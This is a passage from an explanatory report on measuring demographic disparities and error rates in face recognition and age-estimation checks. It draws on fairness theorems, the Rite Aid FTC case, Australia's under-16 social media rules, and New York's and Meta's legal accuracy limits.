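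The standard's most useful rules require testers to state in advance which groups they will compare, which measures they will use and how large a gap they are looking for. This makes it harder for testers to try every measure and publish only the most favorable result.

The standard doesn't set an acceptable gap. It leaves that to regulators and buyers, so a vendor can conform to it while reporting very large disparities. It also excludes age estimation, so an auditor of an age gate can use the formulas but can't claim that the standard was written for that purpose. ISO/IEC lists the document as due for revision.

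### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Even with a perfect measure of the gap, an auditor has to choose which rate should be equal. The earlier formula for precision, P, uses the base rate b and the share f of other people whom the gate wrongly flags. If the gate misses a share m of the class it looks for, the formula becomes

P = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms with f gives

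P(1 − b)f = (1 − P)b(1 − m)

and therefore

f = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − P) ÷ P] × (1 − m)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so b ÷ (1 − b) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the wrongful flag rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

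The same thing happens at an age gate. In this invented example, minors make up 10 per cent of group A's visitors and 40 per cent of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal error rates** | | |
| Minors admitted | 10% | 10% |
| Adults refused | 5% | 5% |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 67% | 92% |
| **Equal precision and equal admission of minors** | | |
| Minors admitted | 10% | 10% |
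| Adults refused | 5% | 30% |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 67% | 67% |

To make precision equal without admitting more minors, the gate could either refuse six times as many of group B's adults or, if the software were good enough, cut group A's wrongful refusals to 0.8 per cent. Either way, the two groups' wrongful refusal rates would be unequal. When base rates differ, a gate that catches any minors can have both equal precision and equal error rates only if it never wrongly refuses an adult, as when its predictions are perfect. Its precision is then 100 per cent for both groups.

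Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They consider three conditions. Calibration means that, in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 belong to the class, and so on for every score. The other two conditions are that people in the class have the same average score in both groups, and that people outside it do too. Call those averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

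(1 − b)x + by = b, which gives x = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × (1 − y)

If b differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, meaning that prediction is perfect.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object to using error rates as a test of fairness, because error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose that 40 per cent of each group belongs to the class the system is meant to flag, and that a score gives each person's true probability of belonging to it. In group A, half the people have a probability of 20 per cent and half have 60 per cent. In group B, everyone has 40 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent flags half of group A, including a third of its members who are outside the class, and nobody in group B. The error rates differ widely, even though both groups have the same base rate and threshold and the score is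 equally accurate for both.

### Which gates the conflict affects

This objection is strongest for predictive tools such as COMPAS, where nobody can know the outcome at the time. It is much weaker for a selfie check, because whether the person holding the phone is the account holder is already a fact, and the number of impostors in a group doesn't make its honest members harder to recognise. Equal false match and false non-match rates are therefore a reasonable goal, and no theorem rules them out. Precision matters only if staff treat every failed match as suspected fraud.

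At an age gate, the objection applies to pooled rates, which depend on the ages in each group. Comparing people of exactly the same age removes most of this effect, and any gap that remains comes mainly from the software or the photographs. The conflict with precision is easy to resolve in favor of equal error rates, because a 30-year-old has a good claim to the same treatment as any other 30-year-old and little reason to care what share of refusals in her group are correct.

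Choosing a measure is hardest for watchlists, because innocent passers-by need a low false alert rate and officers need high precision (a large share of alerts that are correct). If listed people are rarer in one group, police forces can't make both measures equal across groups, but they can publish both and tell officers about the difference.

### Remedies

The earlier bell-curve example of face matching shows what the main remedies do. Pairs of different people score 0 on average in group A and 1 in group B, and genuine pairs score 7 on average in both. False matches are reported per 100,000 pairs.

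| | False matches, A | False matches, B | Genuine pairs rejected, A | Genuine pairs rejected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 4 for everyone | 3 | 135 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Threshold of 5 for everyone | 0.03 | 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 for group A, 5 for group B | 3 | 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Retraining that removes B's shift | 3 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Raising the threshold for everyone protects group B from false matches, although the ratio between the groups rises from 43 to about 110. It also locks out more people in both groups, which operators may not accept for long. British police chiefs reversed their higher threshold within a month. It is still the best quick remedy where false matches do the most damage, because it needs no new software and no information about anyone's group.

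Score adjustment can mean shifting a group's scores or changing what the software compares. Subtracting 1 from all of group B's scores has the same effect as giving group B a threshold of 5. De Freitas Pereira has proposed "patching" the scoring function, according to Biometric Update's *Practical problems in biometric fairness coming ISO standard explored in EAB webinar*. Changing what the software compares is more promising. Biometric Update's *American researchers probe where biometric bias comes in* describes a team that removed facial features shared within demographic groups from two algorithms, while keeping those that distinguish individuals. Four measures of fairness improved, and true match rates did not fall.

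Retraining comes out best in the table only because the example assumes that it works. In NIST's announcement of the 2019 results, Grother called the small gaps for East Asian faces in software from Asia "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data may help. That evidence is indirect, and the operator would still have to test every group again after retraining. If no combination of available software and threshold keeps both errors tolerable for the worst-affected group, the remaining options are not to deploy the system or to use it only for decisions where its errors do little harm.

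### A separate threshold for each group

The argument for group thresholds is that a single threshold applies the same rule to everyone but affects groups unequally. In the face matching example, an impostor from the same group as the account holder is 43 times as likely to get into a group B account as a group A account. Group thresholds work best when all of a group's scores are shifted by the same amount. In the earlier age example, estimates for group B were 1.5 years too high at every age, so thresholds of 25 for group A and 26.5 for group B would equalise both error rates. In the face matching example, only the scores from comparing two different people are shifted, so a group threshold removes the gap in false matches but creates one in lock-outs.

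Using a different threshold for each group also requires knowing each person's group. A passport records sex and date of birth, so a border gate could vary its threshold by those, but passports don't usually record ethnicity. A website checking an anonymous visitor's age has only an image of her face, and inferring her group from it will sometimes give the wrong answer. Mislabelling 10 per cent of group B as group A in the face matching example would raise group B's average false match rate from 3 to about 16 per 100,000. People of mixed ancestry may not fit any group's threshold, and an impostor could try to pass as a member of the group with the laxer one. ISO/IEC advises testers not to infer demographic groups from the same images they are testing, because a distorted image can affect both the label and the match.

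With a watchlist, the police can partly avoid this. They usually know the sex and ethnicity of the people on the list, and most false matches are between people in the same group. They could therefore set a stricter threshold for entries from some groups without classifying anyone who walks past, but they would miss more of the listed people in those groups.

Separate thresholds for each group are legally difficult because they openly treat people differently by race or sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an organisation can sometimes justify a neutral rule that disadvantages one group, but it usually can't justify treating someone worse because of race. The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data,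 which would seem to rule out guessing race at the gate. A single threshold can also be unlawful discrimination if it harms one group disproportionately and the operator has a reasonable alternative. Both risks are reasons to improve the software rather than set separate thresholds. Thresholds by age or sex, taken from a document, are easier to defend than thresholds by race, but an operator would need legal advice before using either.

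### Weighing the gap against the harm

The size of a gap is a poor guide to its importance unless the auditor also knows how each error affects people. Suppose a phone's failure rate is 2 percentage points higher for group B than for group A, and trying again takes 10 seconds. Among 10,000 people in group B, the extra failures cause about 33 minutes of delay in total. Now suppose a benefits system's rate of wrongful lockouts is 0.06 percentage points higher for group B, and each person locked out goes three weeks without money. Among 10,000 people, six more are locked out, and together they lose 18 weeks of income. Howard and colleagues point out that each type of error does its own social harm, which depends on how people use the system. A combined score with equal weights ignores these differences, and an operator choosing α has to judge how harmful each type of error is.

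When an error causes harm that can't be undone, the error rate for the worst-affected group matters more than the average rate or the ratio between groups, and a small absolute gap can be reason enough to stop using the system. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face recognition misidentified them, and correcting the error later couldn't undo their time in custody. An age gate's wrongful refusal is easier to fix, because the customer can show a passport.

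The harm also has to be compared with what would happen without the system. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1 per cent of group A and 3 per cent of group B, while human checkers wrongly refuse 5 and 6 per cent. The humans have the smaller ratio between groups, but replacing the software with them would double group B's wrongful refusals. Grother thinks software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at a demographic group that is new to them. He thinks humans may do better with people they know well, with twins and siblings, and at ruling out a match by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the photographs.

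Many systems use both software and human reviewers. If the software always returns the most similar faces, every search for someone who isn't in the database produces false candidates, and the final error rate depends entirely on the reviewer. If the software returns only faces above a similarity threshold, the final false match rate is the software's rate multiplied by the share of its false matches that reviewers wrongly confirm. Suppose the software falsely flags ten times as many people in group B as in group A, and reviewers wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false matches from group A and 10 per cent of those from group B. Human review would remove at least nine in ten false matches from each group, but the ratio between the groups would double to 20. Testing only the software would miss both the drop in errors and the rise in the ratio, so an audit should put the same cases through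 the software, the reviewers and the two together.

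## Measuring the live system, with retries and appeals

When a face check refuses someone, that person may take another picture, show a passport, ask a member of staff to look, or give up. An error rate for the software alone describes only the first step. An auditor has to follow people from their first attempt to the final outcome to learn how many the whole system shuts out and how many it wrongly lets in.

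### From first attempt to final outcome

Most gates have some or all of these stages.

| Stage | What happens | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture | A phone or fixed camera takes a picture | Unusable images, people who leave |
| Liveness check | Software checks for a live person rather than a photograph or mask | Refusals and the reason given |
| Classifier | Software estimates an age or compares faces | Score, threshold, software version |
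| Retry | The person tries the same check again | Attempt number, result |
| Fallback | The person uses another method, such as a document | Method, result, people who decline |
| Human review | A member of staff looks at the case | Decision, and whether the reviewer saw the software's result |
| Appeal | The person challenges a refusal | Result, days until access returns |

Each stage's failure rate is the share of people who reached that stage and failed it. In this invented example, 10,000 adults from each group try to pass an age gate, and all of them should get in. The fallback is a photograph of an identity document.

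| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the face check | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) | 1.5 |
| Fallback fails, among those refused | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Excluded in the end | 100 (1%) | 450 (4.5%) | 4.5 |

The ratios multiply, so an auditor who tested only the face check would report a gap of 1.5 when the real one is 4.5. The table also shows that reducing fallback failures would help group B most. Bringing them down to group A's level would cut group B's final exclusion to 1.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the same were done for face check refusals. Reducing fallback failures might also require only a longer list of acceptable documents, with no change to the AI.

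Group B's 30 per cent failure rate on the document check has to be measured among people the face check refused. A random sample of group B might fail the document check much less often, because most of them have decent phones. People the face check refused are more likely to have bad cameras, and they have to photograph the document with the same camera.

Some people fail the fallback because they have no passport or don't want to upload one. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says in *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* that social media platforms may not force anyone to prove their age with government ID and must always offer a reasonable alternative. An auditor should count people who decline the fallback as excluded but log them separately, since a better document scanner won't help them.

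The result also depends on when the auditor counts. If every appeal succeeds after two weeks, the final exclusion rate is zero, but a courier who was locked out has still lost two weeks' pay. A better measure is the share of people still shut out after an hour, a day, a week and a month.

### What retries do

A second attempt helps someone whose first picture was blurred but does little for someone whose face the software always misjudges. Suppose the software consistently refuses 2 per cent of adults in group A and 10 per cent in group B, and bad pictures raise the first-attempt refusal rates to 10 and 15 per cent. After three attempts, nearly everyone who was refused only because of a bad picture has passed, and the rates are about 2 and 10 per cent. Retries have lowered the refusal rate for both groups, but group B's rate has gone from 1.5 times group A's to 5 times.

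Retries also give minors more chances. If a minor has a probability p of getting through on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of getting through at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts allowed | Minors admitted, 5% per attempt | Minors admitted, 10% per attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 13 points |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 18 points |
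| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

The formula exaggerates the effect of retries because real attempts aren't independent. A child whose age the software estimates at 12 will get similar estimates on later attempts. If repeated estimates for one child follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the highest of five will be, on average, 1.2 years above the child's usual estimate, and the highest of ten will be 1.5 years above it. Allowing ten attempts is then roughly like lowering the threshold by a year and a half, which uses up half of a three-year buffer.

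eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms allowed children a double-digit number of attempts at an age check, although recommended good practice is no more than five. Some also let users who had been reported as under 16 retake the face check they had already passed. eSafety infers, without a count, that many children probably kept their accounts this way. Some platforms have since capped the number of attempts.

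A cap on attempts should count only those that produce an estimate. If unusable images also count, a group whose pictures fail more often will run out of attempts sooner. Operators can also base the decision on the average of the estimates instead of the highest, and send anyone they have reason to doubt to a different method. The European Commission's guidelines, as Lueks and colleagues describe them, treat a method that minors can easily bypass as ineffective, so a test that allows one attempt per child isn't enough to show that a method is effective.

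### Why appeals misstate error rates

Once a gate is running, the operator learns the truth mainly about people who appeal. Suppose that in the same two groups of 10,000 adults, people in group A are more likely to appeal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Share of them who appeal | 30% | 10% |
| Successful appeals | 300 | 150 |
| Error rate the appeals suggest | 3% | 1.5% |

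The appeals understate both error rates and reverse the gap between the groups. People in group B may not know they can appeal, may not read the language of the form well, or may lack the documents it asks for. The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of the error rate. If only people who have a passport available appeal, nearly all of them will win, whatever the error rate.

Appeals don't reveal wrongful admissions, because children who are wrongly let in have no reason to appeal. Complaints are also an incomplete record of errors. eSafety received some submissions about platforms blocking people aged 16 or over and concluded that this did not appear to be a widespread problem. That may be right, but people who write to a regulator are a small and unrepresentative share of those affected.

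Individual cases can show that a process failed, but not how often it fails. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to the Uber Eats app in 2021 after its selfie checks failed to match him to his account. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Uber settled the claim in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software discriminated. The Commission said he had been given no clear and effective way to challenge the technology, while Uber said its checks included human review. His case is good evidence about the later stages of the process, but finding out whether Black couriers fail the check more often would require the number of checks, failures, deactivations and reinstatements for each group.

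The evidence about the gaming site Roblox is similar. Players who want to chat have to take a video selfie, which is used to estimate their age, and some have reported inaccuracies, according to Ortutay. Some experts also doubt how reliable such tools are for women and certain ethnic groups. These reports and doubts don't provide an error rate for Roblox. Even a rate based on all the site's scans would leave out the players who gave up chatting to avoid being scanned.

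### Checking a random sample

The most direct remedy is to pick people at random and check them by a stronger method, such as an identity document. An operator can reduce the number of checks needed by sampling the people it is least sure about at a higher rate, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose an age gate admits 100,000 people in a month, 10,000 of them with estimates less than two years above the threshold. The operator checks 1,000 of those 10,000 and finds 20 minors. It also checks 1,000 of the other 90,000 and finds one. Each minor in the first sample stands for 10 people and the one in the second stands for 90, so the estimate is

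20 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 290 minors

or 0.29 per cent of the people admitted. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have found only about six minors. The 90 is shaky because it depends on a single child, and the operator should give a margin of error.

To turn this into a wrongful admission rate, the operator also has to sample the people it refused. It must report how many people abandon their accounts when asked for a document, since a 15-year-old who was wrongly admitted has good reason to leave rather than show a passport.

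### Test accounts and surveys in Australia

Australia has produced the most public evidence about a live age gate. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. According to eSafety, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked over 300,000 more by March. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reports that Meta alone had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts by August.

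These totals are a poor measure of errors. One child may have several accounts, and the totals don't show how many of the account holders were under 16 or how many children the platforms missed. eSafety itself warns against using them to judge compliance.

Test accounts give clearer evidence. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test by people who had worked on the government's earlier technology trial. They opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, giving the holder's age as 16, and no platform asked for proof. The testers concluded that the failure comes before any face check, when software is supposed to pick out likely minors from their online activity. Even an accurate face check can't stop children if this software doesn't flag them for it.

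Fifty accounts averages out to five or six per platform. If a platform challenged 40 per cent of such accounts, there would still be about a one in 13 chance that it challenged none of five, so the test can't rule out occasional checks on any one platform. A new account also gives the software little activity to assess, so the test is better evidence about sign-up than about what happens months later.

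The third source is surveys. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares children's answers before the rule took effect with their answers about three months after. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The main analysis used 803 children, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. With a sample that size, the second figure has a margin of error of about 3 points from sampling alone.

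Asked why they still had an account, 50.2 per cent said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. The 18.2 per cent is not the age estimation software's error rate, because the denominator includes children the software never checked and leaves out those it judged correctly, who may have lost their accounts. The figure still supports the testers' conclusion that missing checks matter more than wrong estimates.

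Survey results also depend on who is asked. In eSafety's earlier survey of 898 parents, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent, a much larger drop than the children reported. That survey covered children aged 8 to 15 and took place a few weeks earlier, which may explain some of the difference. But the later survey also found that the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, so some of the drop parents reported may be due to children hiding their accounts.

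In October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that eSafety was preparing a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. eSafety had not filed it by 20 October, according to Stanciuc, and the platforms say they are complying. The next month Australia's highest court heard challenges to the law itself (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). To win penalties, eSafety has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and showing that some children are still on it won't be enough. Records of each stage, such as how many attempts a platform allowed and how long it took to flag an account, are therefore likely to matter more in court than the number of accounts removed.

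### What Rite Aid didn't record

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its shops from October 2012 to July 2020, according to Fortune (2023). Cameras compared customers with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and sent alerts to employees' phones. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought a case in December 2023, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology (Zahn, 2023, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*). The company settled without confirming or denying the charges, so what follows are allegations.

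The FTC (2023) says that Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of either supplier's software. The first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second let employees mark a "bad match". Company policy required employees to record an outcome for every alert in the second system, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

With that much missing, the records can't give an error rate. For example, if a third of the recorded alerts were false, the share of all alerts that were false could be anywhere from 11 to 78 per cent.

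The FTC found many likely errors anyway by looking for implausible alerts. More than 5,000 came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had put the person on the list. More than 2,000 came so soon before or after an alert for the same listed person in a distant city that one person could hardly have caused both. One list entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops. Any operator with several sites can run checks like these on its own logs without identifying anyone. The checks give only a rough minimum for the number of errors, because they miss false alerts in shops near where the listed person lives.

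The evidence about demographic groups is less direct. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in shops where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in shops where White people were. Alerts for list entries with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, so these differences suggest higher error rates for Black, Asian and female customers, but don't measure those rates. Worse cameras in some shops could also have lowered the scores.

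The difference in exposure is easier to calculate. About 80 per cent of Rite Aid shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition as a shop in a area where White people were the largest group. Customers there would have faced more false alerts even if the software had the same error rate for every group.

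### Reviewers who defer to the software

Reviewers who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes may assume that it is right. The FTC describes an incident in which Rite Aid's system matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before realising the mistake. They usually couldn't see the software's confidence score for a match, and nobody had trained them to compare faces. When their instructions for an alert were only to observe a customer or offer help, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

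An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the software by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 4 per cent of pairs of photographs of different people when they see only the photographs, but 12 per cent when the screen also says "match". Seeing the software's result has then tripled their error rate. The operator should make this comparison separately for each group, with enough pairs to detect a difference.

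Reviewers can also be too reluctant to change an account's status. According to eSafety, some social media platforms respond to a report about a child by having a moderator look through the account for signs that the holder is under 16. If the moderator finds none, the account stays open without an age check. A 14-year-old who posts little and never mentions school could pass this review. Reporting test accounts with known ages would measure how often reviewers leave a child's account open.

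### The privacy cost of appeals and audits

Appeals and audits both involve collecting the documents that a face check was meant to make unnecessary. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into an outside company that handled its customer support. According to The Record, the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The company held the photographs to review appeals about age. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs, but Discord said the numbers in circulation were incorrect and part of an extortion attempt.

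The people at risk had contacted Discord about their age, some presumably because an earlier check had got it wrong. In the example with two groups, if everyone who is refused uploads a document, 1,500 people in group B and 1,000 in group A run this risk. The group with more wrongful refusals is therefore also more exposed to identity theft.

Operators can reduce the danger by deleting the document as soon as someone has checked it and keeping only the result, the date, the method and the software version. Meta promises to delete IDs within 30 days, and a later Discord test with the identity company Persona allowed storage for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). But quick deletion means nobody can recheck old decisions after finding a fault. A reasonable compromise is to keep images only from people who consent, and to use those for later tests.

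### Drift and when to test again

Error rates can change after an audit, a problem known as drift. The supplier may update the software, a new phone may process pictures differently, or different people may start using the service. Rite Aid's cameras didn't adjust to changes in daylight, according to an employee quoted by the FTC, so the time of day could also affect the results.

A simple alarm is to plot the refusal rate each week and investigate when it leaves the range

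r ± 3√(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

where r is the usual rate and n is the number of checks that week. With a usual rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 checks, the range is 9.1 to 10.9 per cent. For a group with only 200 checks a week it is 3.6 to 16.4 per cent, so the group's refusal rate could rise by half and usually cause no alarm. Adding up 13 weeks of results narrows the range to about 8.2 to 11.8 per cent, but by then the group has lived with the fault for three months.

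The refusal rate can also stay steady while both errors get worse, if the gate refuses more adults and admits more minors. Or it can jump because schools have closed for the summer and more children are trying to get in. An operator therefore needs to run each new version on a fixed set of images from volunteers whose ages or identities it knows. Because the old and new versions judge the same people, only the cases that change matter. If b adults passed before and fail now, and c failed before and pass now, then

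(b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

will rarely exceed 2 by chance. Suppose that among 2,000 adults in group B, the new version refuses 60 whom the old one passed and passes 30 whom it refused. The result is 3.2, so the update has almost certainly made things worse for group B, even if the average over all groups has improved. NIST's age estimation tests showed how unevenly updates can work, when a new version cut one supplier's errors for African boys but not for East Asian boys.

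The operator needs volunteers to test a new camera or screen. It can also run the new software on live images for a few weeks, recording the software's decisions without acting on them.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Software version or supplier | Both error rates for every group |
| Camera, app or lighting | Image capture and liveness, with volunteers |
| Threshold or retry limit | Both error rates, counting all attempts |
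| Length or make-up of a watchlist | False alerts for every group |
| Country or type of user | Groups the last audit left out |
| Fallback, reviewers or appeal process | Final exclusion for every group |
| Weekly rate outside its range, or a run of similar complaints | The stage where the problem seems to start |

Operators should also repeat the whole audit on a fixed date, because slow changes may never set off an alarm, and someone must have the authority to act on the results. The FTC says that employees in the Bronx added a photograph to Rite Aid's list in May 2020, and that by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts, and in each of those cases they recorded a bad match, but the photograph stayed on the list.

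## Error limits written into law and settlements

Some of these error rates now have legal limits. From 25 January 2027, social media platforms in New York must keep the share of minors they mistake for adults below fixed percentages. In August 2026 Meta accepted similar limits for Instagram and Facebook. Each limit specifies a test, and its effect depends on who takes the test and which results count as errors.

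### New York's ceilings

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act requires a parent's consent before a platform can give minors a feed that recommends posts based on what it knows about them. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) explains that the law covers platforms whose users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on these feeds. Users who haven't shown that they are adults can still see posts from the accounts they follow, for example in chronological order.

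The state's Attorney General published the final rules on 28 July 2026. Platforms may estimate age from a face, infer it from data such as an email address, or check a document, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the five ceilings that each method must stay within. The last three columns below apply the earlier bell-curve example, in which an age estimator is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 years. The columns also assume equal numbers of minors at each age within a band.

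| Age | New York's ceiling | Admitted at a threshold of 18 | Admitted at 20 | Admitted at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 12% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 16 | 8% | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| 17 | 15% | 37% | 16% | 9% |

With no age buffer, this estimator fails in four of the five bands. With a threshold of 20 it still fails in three, and with 21 it passes in all five. Real software needs a buffer too. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *New York Office of the Attorney General’s Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*, note that even the best algorithms in NIST's tests had a more than 25 per cent chance of estimating a 17-year-old as 18 or over.

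Good products can still meet the ceilings fairly easily, since the best algorithms admit about 2 per cent of 17-year-olds at an age threshold of 25. A platform that buys one of these algorithms can use a smaller buffer and refuse fewer young adults. Andy Lulham of Verifymy, which sells age checks based on email addresses, told Biometric Update that the allowances for 16- and 17-year-olds were pragmatic for this reason.

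Because the age bands are wide, the measured error rate depends partly on how many people of each age the tester recruits. If a tester recruits equal numbers at each age from 8 to 13, a method that passes nobody under 13 can pass 6 per cent of 13-year-olds and still meet the 1 per cent ceiling. If the tester recruits mostly 8-year-olds, the ceiling does little to limit how many older children pass. A certificate therefore needs to state how many people of each age took the test.

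### Inconclusive results and circumvention

The five ceilings exclude inconclusive results, such as those from photographs too blurred to use. A second standard, the total accuracy minimum, applies the same five percentages to wrongful admissions and inconclusive results combined, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Rescorla and Cooper write that the proposed rules required every method to meet the first standard and at least one to meet the second.

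Suppose 1,000 17-year-olds take a face check, and the software classifies 100 of them as adults and gives no result for another 150. The wrongful admission rate is 10 per cent of everyone tested, or about 12 per cent of those who got a result, both within the 15 per cent ceiling. Wrongful admissions and missing results together make up 25 per cent of everyone tested, so the method fails the second standard.

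An inconclusive result can lead to a minor being let in. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* reports that a platform may presume a user to be an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor. If at least one of those methods meets the total accuracy minimum and its certified rates hold in live use, at most 15 per cent of 17-year-olds can get in this way, because they would need an inconclusive result from that method too.

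The buffer makes it less clear which results count as "inconclusive". With a threshold of 21, the estimator in the table judges 28 per cent of 17-year-olds to be at least 18 but under 21. If the tester records them as minors, the combined rate is 9 per cent and the method passes, but if they are recorded as inconclusive, the rate is 37 per cent and it fails badly. Rescorla and Cooper found the proposed rules unclear on this point, though the examples in the proposal suggested recording these users as minors.

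Each ceiling also applies to one method at a time. Suppose a platform offers two methods that each wrongly admit 15 per cent of 17-year-olds, and lets anyone who fails the first try the second. If the errors are independent, about 28 per cent of them will get in. For this reason, the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants future rules to set a standard for the whole set of methods.

Methods must also detect at least 98 per cent of attempts at circumvention, such as holding up a photograph of an adult. The measured detection rate depends on which attacks the tester chooses. If the software detects all of 900 printed photographs and 80 of 100 doctored videos, its overall rate is 98 per cent. With 500 attacks of each kind and the same detection rate for each, the overall rate would be 90 per cent. In both cases, a teenager who uses a doctored video has a one in five chance of getting in.

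The proposal told testers to weight attacks by how common they are, which helps but requires someone to know those frequencies. Rescorla and Cooper add that some of the most popular tricks don't involve a face, such as using a virtual private network to appear to be outside New York. A platform might have to collect precise location data to catch people doing this. Rescorla and Cooper would replace the 98 per cent requirement with a duty to take appropriate steps against the most common tricks. That would protect privacy better, but a platform could more easily claim to have met it. Reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of attack would at least show where a method is weak.

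### Annual certification

An accredited outside body must test and certify every method each year. According to Inside Privacy, the required tests include checks of wrongful admissions, wrongful refusals, inconclusive results, circumvention and data security. Platforms must keep the results for at least 10 years. They must also record each month how many users tried each method, how many got a result and how many the platform turned down for circumvention. These records could reveal drift between annual certifications.

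Few organisations can do the testing so far. The British certifier ACCS says it is the only accredited body offering certification against ISO/IEC 27566 and IEEE 2089.1, the two standards named in the final rules. It made this claim in *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), issued a week before those rules. Its customers can add the New York tests to an existing certificate.

The proposal's sample-size requirements were poorly drafted. They called for "statistically significant results", using the population of New York State as a baseline. Rescorla and Cooper point out that statistical significance applies to testing a hypothesis, not to measuring a single rate, and that a sample's precision hardly depends on the size of the population. They suggested requiring a stated margin of error at a stated confidence level. Without one, a tester could examine 100 children aged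 7 or under, see no errors and report a rate of zero, though confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent requires examining about 3,000 children.

The certification reports don't have to be public, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Every certified method will have a measured rate of wrongly refusing adults, but only the platforms, the testers and the Attorney General's office are guaranteed to see it.

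### Meta's settlement

A federal judge approved Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general on 26 August 2026. The settlement defines the U18 false positive rate as the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta incorrectly identifies as 18 or over, excluding those who circumvent the check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reproduces the clause that sets the limits. The last column below shows how many errors the limits would allow if 1,000 minors of each age from 13 to 17 took the check and every rate were at its ceiling.

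| | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 | Admitted out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods Meta buys, within one year | 3% | 10% | 290 |
| Meta's own methods, within one year | 7% | 14% | 490 |
| Meta's own methods, within two years | 5% | 10% | 350 |
| New York's rules | 1% at 13, 2% at 14 and 15 | 8% at 16, 15% at 17 | 280 |

Summaries of these limits differ. EFF writes that both kinds of method must reach an error rate of 3 per cent for ages 13 to 15 within two years, but the clause sets 5 per cent for Meta's own methods.

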